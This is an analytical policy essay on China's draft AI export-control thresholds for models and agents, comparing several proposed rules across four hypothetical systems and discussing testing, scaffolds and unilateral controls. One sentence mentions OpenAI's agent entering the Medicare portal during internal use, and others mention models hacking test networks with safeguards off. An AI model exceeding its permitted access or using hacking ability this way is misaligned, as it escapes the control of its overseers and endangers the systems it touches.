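Announcement No. 48 sets its technical thresholds in an annex. The figures given here for models and agents come from a summary of those thresholds in the magazine Nanfengchuang (Rong 2026, *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*), which may omit some of the annex's definitions or conditions.

A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
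- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first two tests measure model scale, but a mixture-of-experts model can meet one without the other. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens. It would meet the parameter test with only about an eighth of the compute needed to meet the compute test.

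Rong names three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would meet the ranking test. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not control DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept its weights private.

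The ranking test covers models that are small but very capable, and it stays current as the field improves. However, its result also depends on competitors' models. A Chinese company could sign a contract to supply the ninth-best model in the world, and two months later three American releases could push that model to twelfth. The company would then no longer need a licence under this test, although its model would be as capable as before. The summary also leaves unclear whose ranking counts, and a model may be eighth on one leaderboard and fifteenth on another.

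Separate entries in the draft would ban exports of models that provide services after training on what China classifies as "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", a lower category. These entries protect the data and would apply to models of any size.

### The agent entry

The draft treats agents separately from the models inside them. Its main test for agents would restrict any agent technology that meets all the conditions in at least one row of this table.

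| Ability | Quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in breaking down the task and 90% success on subtasks |
| Coordination | At least 60 agents working together at the same time | No more than twice a single agent's completion time, and at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing tools and 90% success when combining three or more |

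These conditions do not include training compute or parameter count. A small model in a good scaffold could meet them even though a huge model in a chat window could not.

A second test concerns fast decisions in changing situations, like those in a strategy game. Here the technology must meet every condition:

- it plans at least 20 steps deep, or runs at least 10 agents at once;
- it makes complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units;
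- it beats 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark.

Rong connects this test with military technology. A program that directs ten units in a strategy game has something in common with one that directs ten drones, although drones also face wind, jamming and missing information. Office agents built on large language models would often fail the test because they take seconds to write a plan. Game-playing systems from NetEase, Tencent and Inspir.ai would be more likely to pass, since Rong reports that they already outplay more than 99% of top professionals at games such as *StarCraft II*. Companies could still sell the games abroad but would need a licence to export the decision engine behind them.

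The strictest entry on agents considers both capability and purpose. According to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), it would ban the export of high-performance agents used specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, the defence industry, core government work and similarly sensitive settings. "High-performance" means meeting the thresholds of the restricted entry. An agent that plans 25 steps for a travel agency would therefore need an export licence, while one with the same score built for a weapons manufacturer could not be exported at all.

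This combination distinguishes a dangerous agent from a capable office assistant, which general agent tests cannot do, but only if the developer built the agent for a sensitive use. A foreign army could use the travel agency's agent for military logistics, and officials would have to catch that by asking about the buyer when they review the licence.

### Would an ordinary product pass?

In the planning test, the 90% success rate applies to subtasks, not to the whole job. Suppose an office agent organises a conference by breaking the work into 20 subtasks, such as comparing venues, sending invitations and ordering lunch. If each subtask has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the agent completes all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). To finish the whole job 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each subtask. An agent could therefore meet the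 test and still be too unreliable for a company to use unsupervised.

A subtask also has no fixed size. One developer might count "book the venue" as one subtask, while another might divide it into opening the website, choosing a date, entering the details and paying. The same agent doing the same work could therefore fall on either side of the Chinese test's threshold, depending on how its developer counts. METR's time horizon at least ties each task to the time a skilled person needs.

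Companies already advertise products that can complete tasks of far more than 20 steps. DoNews' *智能体*, a news page on agents, reports that the Chinese company Unisound launched a model in June 2026 that can break down and complete workflows of more than 100 steps. This is the company's own description, and it does not include the success rates that the draft requires. Still, it suggests that 20 steps was not an unusual goal for a commercial product four months before the draft appeared.

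The coordination test is hard to interpret without more detail. If 60 agents do the same job as a single agent, the team could take almost twice as long and still pass, but nobody would have a reason to buy it. If each agent has its own job, finishing all 60 within twice the time of one means doing at least 30 times as much work per hour, which is a much more demanding standard. "Consistency" could mean that the agents agree with one another or that repeating the task produces the same result.

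Whether an agent meets the tool-use threshold depends heavily on its scaffold. An agent connected to 199 tools is below the limit, and connecting one more could put it above without any change to the model. The required success rate is more meaningful. To succeed 90% of the time with three tools in a row, an agent needs about 96.5% reliability with each, again assuming independent errors. Even so, general office agents are meant to connect to many tools and choose the right one. Rong expects that productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could all fall under the main test.

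Rong's summary names no benchmark for any of these figures. China also had no established method for rating agents that Announcement No. 48 could use, because the industry was still developing one in 2026. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *《人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2026), published in February to explain a draft standard, proposed a common framework for grading agents. It argued that agents need tests based on real business tasks, unlike tests of a model's basic knowledge.

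The missing benchmark matters more because exporters decide for themselves whether the registration requirement applies. An exporter that wants to avoid registering can test its agent on difficult tasks, where it completes only 85% of subtasks, without falsifying anything or training the model to underperform. A competitor with an equally good agent could test it on easier tasks and conclude that it must register. The entry for milling machines avoids this problem by specifying the test method.

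The ministries could fix much of this by naming a set of tasks, a computing budget and a testing laboratory in the final version. They also promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but the last revision came fifteen months before this draft. METR's horizons double every 3.6 months, so they would grow about eighteenfold over a gap that long. A limit of 20 steps is therefore unlikely to single out advanced agents for long.

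### Cyber and biology have their own entries

The draft has separate entries for hacking, so it does not rely on the agent thresholds to cover it. Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with a commerce ministry spokesperson, gives two examples. One entry bans the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Mutating the code means changing it so that it looks different each time, which helps it avoid detection. The other entry restricts the export of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities.

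The ban resembles the Wassenaar entry for software that generates intrusion software, but it is stricter because no licence is available. Allowing licences for vulnerability discovery permits defensive work. A general coding agent, however, can have both the banned ability and the ability to discover vulnerabilities. An agent that finds a flaw often writes an exploit to confirm it, and someone could ask the same agent to disguise the code. Whether such an agent is banned, restricted or free to export could depend on whether officials look at its purpose or at everything it can do.

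The draft also has separate entries for biology, which would ban exports of certain technologies involving disease-causing microbes. The ministry justifies the ban as protecting public health and national biosecurity. Chinese officials have thus used action thresholds for agents in general and separate entries for fields where the danger lies in specialised knowledge. This arrangement is more plausible than relying on an agent test to identify a model that designs viruses.

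### What the exclusions leave

For most foreign users, how they obtain an AI system matters more than whether it meets a threshold. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's proposals cover deploying restricted models overseas but exclude access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The spokesperson's interview and Announcement No. 48 give more detail.

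| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Restricted model used through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version of a restricted model on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence or similar easy treatment |
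| Restricted technology installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easy treatment |
| Restricted technology installed locally for a foreign customer | Licence |
| Sale of the technology, licensing of intellectual property, or foreign takeover of its owner | Registration now, with licensing planned for restricted technologies |

Because the catalogue excludes API access, a foreign intelligence service could use a restricted Chinese model through an API without triggering the controls, much as the group in Anthropic's espionage case used an American service. The exclusion makes commercial sense because Chinese companies sell much of their AI through APIs. Providers can also still close an account. But the controls do little to prevent misuse by customers who don't want the model's weights.

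The open-source exemption leaves an even larger gap. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published the weights of models that pass more than 80% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, and anyone abroad can download those models and build an agent around them. The draft treats new releases slightly differently. Publishing AI technology would still count as an export but would qualify for near-immediate permission. It is unclear from the interview whether this would apply to banned technologies, such as the generation of malicious code. If it did, a company could publish technology that it was forbidden to sell abroad.

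After these exclusions, the agent entry mainly covers transfers of unpublished technology. A Chinese company would need permission to install its best agent framework on a Gulf state's servers, sell the source code to a foreign competitor or license the design. But it could keep selling subscriptions to the same agent in both countries. The US letter had roughly the opposite effect, because it stopped people from using Anthropic's service, and Anthropic had not been selling the weights of either model.

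### The blocked sale of Manus

One such transfer had already caused a dispute before the ministries drafted the agent entry. Manus, a company that began in China, attracted wide attention in early 2025 with a general-purpose agent. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build the agent technology into Meta's products.

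Rong reports that several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks of the news. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. According to DoNews, Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus by June. In August Manus announced that it was independent again. Critics at Fudan University's development institute called the original plan "bathing-style" expansion, meaning that a company washes off its Chinese identity in another country before selling technology developed in China.

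The government blocked the sale through investment review and did not have to show that the agent met any technical threshold. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes the decision as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive. Rong says the case also helped bring about the new catalogue. The ministry calls the revision routine, but the registration rules cover transfers of ownership or control to a foreign party, as in the Manus deal.

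If the draft had been law in 2025, it could have applied earlier than the investment review did. Moving the technology to the Singapore company, months before Meta announced its offer, might itself have required a licence if the agent met one of the thresholds. Outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 give officials another way to stop such moves.

The case also shows why a government might want an agent entry in addition to limits on model scale. A company can build a valuable agent on someone else's models. When it sells the business, the buyer gets the scaffold, know-how and staff, but there may be no large set of weights. A limit of 2 trillion parameters would not cover that sale, but a test of planning or tool use could.

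## Proposed rules applied to the same four systems

China's draft uses scale, ranking, agent skills and purpose side by side. Most other proposals rest mainly on one basis, and their supporters naturally choose examples that suit them. Applying each proposal to the same four systems makes the errors easier to compare. The systems are hypothetical but resemble real products:

- A closed frontier model that its developer offers over a network, with a browser, a command line and other tools. It took more than 10^26 operations to train and can break into well-protected test networks when its safeguards are off.
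- A mid-sized open-weight model in a public scaffold. It uses 30 billion parameters for each of 30 trillion training tokens, so it took about 5.4 × 10^24 operations to train. It can write working exploits for many known flaws.
- A small biological design model, trained with about 10^22 operations, that can suggest changes to make a listed virus more infectious. Its developer has not published the weights and wants to send them to a foreign laboratory.
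- An office agent that books travel and files invoices. A small software firm sells it as an online service and rents the model inside it from a large developer.

A good rule would bring the first three systems, but not the office agent, to an official's attention. The official would not have to refuse them, and might learn of the open model too late to change much.

### Six proposals

One approach uses scale to decide which models to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute, capability and risk thresholds different roles, with compute as an "initial filter". Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* sketches a European version in which developers evaluate every model above 10^25 operations, and capability thresholds then determine how strict the security duties should be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises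 between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure, and the two-step approach is an attempt to cover both.

Governments could instead write entries only for dangerous fields. The nearest American example is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention training compute or general autonomy. The scheme is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models expressly avoids authorising mandatory licences. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a mandatory licence on Anthropic.

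Watson (2025), in *Beyond Compute*, proposes a weighted score. Her worry is that limits on compute alone will push developers towards methods that are harder to see, such as training spread across many small computers, or scaffolds that add agency without any retraining. She lists 13 factors, each scored from, say, 0 to 10:

**total score = sum of (factor score × weight)**

Autonomy and emergent capabilities each have a weight of 11%. Algorithmic efficiency, run-time computing and openness have 9% each, training compute has 7%, and scaffolding and tool use together have 4%. The two factors that describe action, autonomy and scaffolding/tool use, total 15%, so moving a model from a chat window into a scaffold could add at most 1.5 points out of 10 through them.

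Adding factors also hides danger in a single field. Suppose the biological model scores 10 for emergent capabilities and 2 for everything else, while the office agent scores 5 throughout. The biological model's total is about 2.9 and the office agent's is 5.0, so any threshold low enough to include the biological model would also include the office agent. A regulator could change the weights, but Watson does not derive them from evidence about harm, and it is hard to see what evidence would show whether autonomy's weight should be 11% or 30%.

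In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose defining the harm before choosing a measure. They count an AI system as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain a decisive advantage in conflict. A system also qualifies if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do these things, whatever its developer intended, or if it materially helps others do them. They take this approach from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which judges weapons by their effects and use as well as their physical form.

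Their definition ignores scale. To justify this, they point to the Ukrainian military's use of models with only millions of parameters, and to a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. To exclude ordinary research, they require that the harm be immediate or achievable with "trivial modification". A crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to find military targets therefore does not qualify as dual-use.

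Humanitarian law is an awkward source for a control list, though, because states review a new weapon knowing roughly how their own forces will use it, while a licensing officer has to judge a product before a foreign buyer has used it. To address this, Gupta and Reddie propose tests for particular harmful tasks, each specifying the data, scoring, operational setting and hardware. A chemical test, for example, would require a system to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, because describing a known nerve agent shows only knowledge.

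*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer. Its sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The paper compares AI companies with banks, whose products, unlike drugs, change quickly and can become risky when the firm's procedures fail. Rules on the firm could also cover the theft of a training method, or a dangerous combination of two models that would each look acceptable alone. The proposal is for domestic regulation, but a government could impose export-control obligations on the same firms.

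The last option is to rely on end-use controls alone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing thresholds specify what developers should do as capability rises but little about who may obtain that capability. End-use controls could fill that gap. SIPRI would extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based regulation because lawmakers cannot foresee the uses of a general model and users cannot detect dangers that arise in training. Their objection is weaker for exports, where officials mainly need to know about a particular buyer.

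### What each rule catches

The comparison sets the scale filter at 10^26 operations, ignores the exemption for published software, and assumes that a rule can cover service access.

| Rule | Frontier service | Open model with scaffold | Biological model | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale filter, then tests | Caught | Missed | Missed | Disputed |
| Entries for dangerous fields | Caught | Caught | Caught only if biology has its own entry | Disputed |
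| Weighted score | Caught | Disputed | Probably missed | Probably wrongly caught |
| Effects-based definition | Caught | Caught | Caught, but disputed for versions that need retraining | Left alone, but military logistics is disputed |
| Rule on the developer | Caught | Disputed | Missed | Left alone, unless a large developer makes it |
| End-use control alone | Caught only if the provider knows the user's purpose | Missed | Caught only if the exporter knows the purpose | Left alone |

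The office agent's classification is disputed under both rules that use capability tests because testers could examine either the finished service or the model inside it. The service can reach a calendar, booking sites and an accounts program, and it would fail a hacking test, but the model might pass one if given a command line. Testing the finished service makes more sense because customers never receive the model's weights. If the firm installed the weights on a customer's server, officials should test the model without the office scaffold, because the customer could replace the scaffold.

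A weighted score might or might not classify the open model as dual-use. Its modest scale lowers the total, but full marks for openness add 0.9 points that the closed service does not get. Under a developer rule, the result depends on who trained the model. The rule would cover a company that spends $2 billion a year but not one that spends $900 million, even if both published equally capable models. The people who wrote the public scaffold may have spent almost nothing, so the rule might not cover them either.

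As described, the biological model fits the effects-based definition because it already suggests changes to a dangerous virus. But suppose its developer had left such viruses out of the training data, and a recipient could restore the ability with two days of further training. Gupta and Reddie exclude systems that need "substantial retraining", but they don't say how much retraining counts as substantial. As training tools improve, the modification a model needs could also go from substantial to trivial while its weights stay the same.

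A similar problem arises with the office agent if an army uses it to move supplies. Gupta and Reddie's definition can cover military logistics, but only where AI could plausibly change the outcome of a war. That should exclude booking train tickets. A planning agent that keeps an army supplied would be harder to judge, and applying an end-use control to the buyer would be simpler than deciding whether the agent could change a war's outcome.

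Across the four systems, entries for dangerous fields and Gupta and Reddie's effects-based definition produce the fewest clear errors. The definition would probably become a set of field entries once officials wrote the tests, so the two are more similar than they first appear. Both depend much more on good testing than a developer rule or an end-use control does.

### Who tests, and when

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the main difficulty with relying on developers for this testing. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. A spending threshold avoids that incentive because it does not depend on test results. A capability rule would need either testing by someone other than the developer or a duty to test that applies before anyone knows the result.

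Export officials may not be the right people to test AI systems. The Centre for Future Generations doubted that existing dual-use bodies have the expertise to detect general capabilities with uses in several fields. Gupta and Reddie propose that CAISI design the tests and run them on secure computers belonging to the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power. They also want independent researchers and civil society involved, so that large AI companies cannot define security in a way that protects their market.

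The June order gives the central decision to the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because the same agency sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Because their contracts limit outside work, they do not depend on AI developers for money. Their dependence on the Defense Department might make them slow to challenge the NSA, but a second team would at least have to repeat the measurements.

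The federation accepts that another assessor adds time and expense but considers both manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. This is plausible for a few dozen frontier models but much less so for every small biological model or office product, so regulators would still need a cheap way to choose what to test. For biological models, they could use audited declarations of which organisms appear in the training data. For office products, the government could test the underlying model once and accept a short description of each vendor's tools.

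Testing before release is essential for open weights because nobody can recall them afterward. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, August 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its voluntary cyber tests. The June order allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. METR's time-horizon measurements take one to two weeks, so a month seems long enough for a standard set of tests, though perhaps not for investigating a surprising result.

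Officials can keep testing a service after its release. But even a test before release may come too late for some risks, because the developer may already be running the model internally, as OpenAI was when its agent entered the Medicare portal.

Secrecy is another obstacle to turning these tests into a licensing rule. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them. The government could keep the test questions secret and still tell exporters which skills count, how officials score them and how to appeal.

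CAISI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, now apparently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been told to report informally to a White House office. An assessment that blocks a foreign competitor's product or clears a favoured company's would be easier to trust if political staff did not supervise the body that made it.

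An essay in Lawfare discusses an alternative the administration is considering, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and developers could appeal first to that agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could hire specialists more easily than an export office could. But the industry would have a large influence over it, and decisions about export licences can involve intelligence about foreign buyers that officials would not want to share with AI companies.

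### Weights, scaffold or access

Even a perfect test would not settle what the law controls. The AI Diffusion Rule listed model weights as a controlled item. The letter to Anthropic appeared to cover the model itself and remote access to it, and Mayer Brown calls both steps novel. The letter also did not identify the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use, though the legal definition of technology depends on such a link.

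The claim over remote access is particularly uncertain, given the older official advice on cloud computing. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers think the bureau lacks that power now. One Anthropic customer, which has employees in Canada, sued in June, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority.

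The right control varies across the four systems. For the biological model, the obvious item to control is the weights, because they contain the dangerous skill and the laboratory wants to receive them. The developer of the frontier service keeps the weights, so a control would affect foreign users only if it covered access. A narrow duty to check customers who want the model with its cyber safeguards off would cover the riskiest access without requiring a licence for every chat.

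General scaffolds are poor candidates for control. The open model's scaffold is already public, and the office agent's scaffold does little without a good model. Controls make more sense for a scaffold specially designed to manage attacks, though existing entry 4D004 may already cover that kind.

Mayer Brown suggests that once the bureau has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish them under 0Y521, a holding category in the US control list. Developers would then know the threshold, and similar models would receive similar treatment. Such treatment was not assured in June, when Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

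### Tools added after export

Suppose the bureau licenses a model for a foreign hospital that wants help with patient records. The hospital's contractor later gives the model a command line and a public hacking scaffold. The weights are unchanged, but the system can now do something that the original test, run with a database and a text editor, did not measure.

Gupta and Reddie's modification test partly solves this problem. If adding a free scaffold takes an afternoon, the modification is trivial, and officials should treat the bare weights as if they already had the ability. Testers should therefore use the strongest public scaffolds, even if the exporter plans to supply weaker ones. This approach doesn't cover a scaffold that a skilled team spends months building for one purpose, or a public one that appears a year later.

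The November 2026 chip rule continues to apply after a chip is sold. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when someone switches a chip from a permitted use to supplying Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold, even if the chip's current holder took no part in the original export. The rule also continues to cover American chips inside a foreign-made product. A licence for weights could work the same way, requiring new permission to connect them to attack tools or build them into another company's agent.

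Enforcement would be much harder because a large data centre needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, while a scaffold may be a few files that a contractor writes in private. Officials would depend on audits, informants or traces left by an attack. The condition would still give honest buyers a clear duty and let a government punish dishonest ones, but it would not prevent the change. Service access avoids much of this difficulty.

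### Controls by one state

Even a well-designed control could send customers elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the day after the June restriction on Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any company could download and use without borders. Also after the restriction, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

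These examples are better evidence of a marketing opportunity than of lost customers. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the restriction could have affected only the timing and promotion of its release. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report growth in the use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Their share rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices could explain much of it. Still, a foreign company that lost Fable 5 overnight had a good reason to keep a downloadable model as a backup.

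A unilateral control also affects staff at the exporting country's own laboratories. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Under the deemed export rule, a strict control can keep these engineers away from the model they built. Before the June restriction, Hoefer (2025) warned in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* that broad American controls could encourage companies to move research abroad.

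The force of the objection depends on the system:

- For the frontier service, one state might gain several months before open models catch up.
- For the open model, a new control gains almost nothing after publication.
- For the biological model, the training compute is within reach of many laboratories, so the scarce parts are the data and expertise. A control helps only if the other countries that have them adopt it too.
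- For the office agent, a control would mostly transfer sales to a foreign firm.

China may not remain an unrestricted alternative. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes Chinese officials weighing the global spread of their open models against worries about hacking. The October draft followed three months later, but its exclusions would still let most foreign customers switch to a Chinese supplier.

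Hoefer proposes that allies agree on tiers based on risk and intended use, and share testing laboratories and pre-approved licences. For the biological model, this could mean that Washington, Brussels and Tokyo all accept the same declaration and test, so a laboratory would gain little by buying from a country with looser checks.
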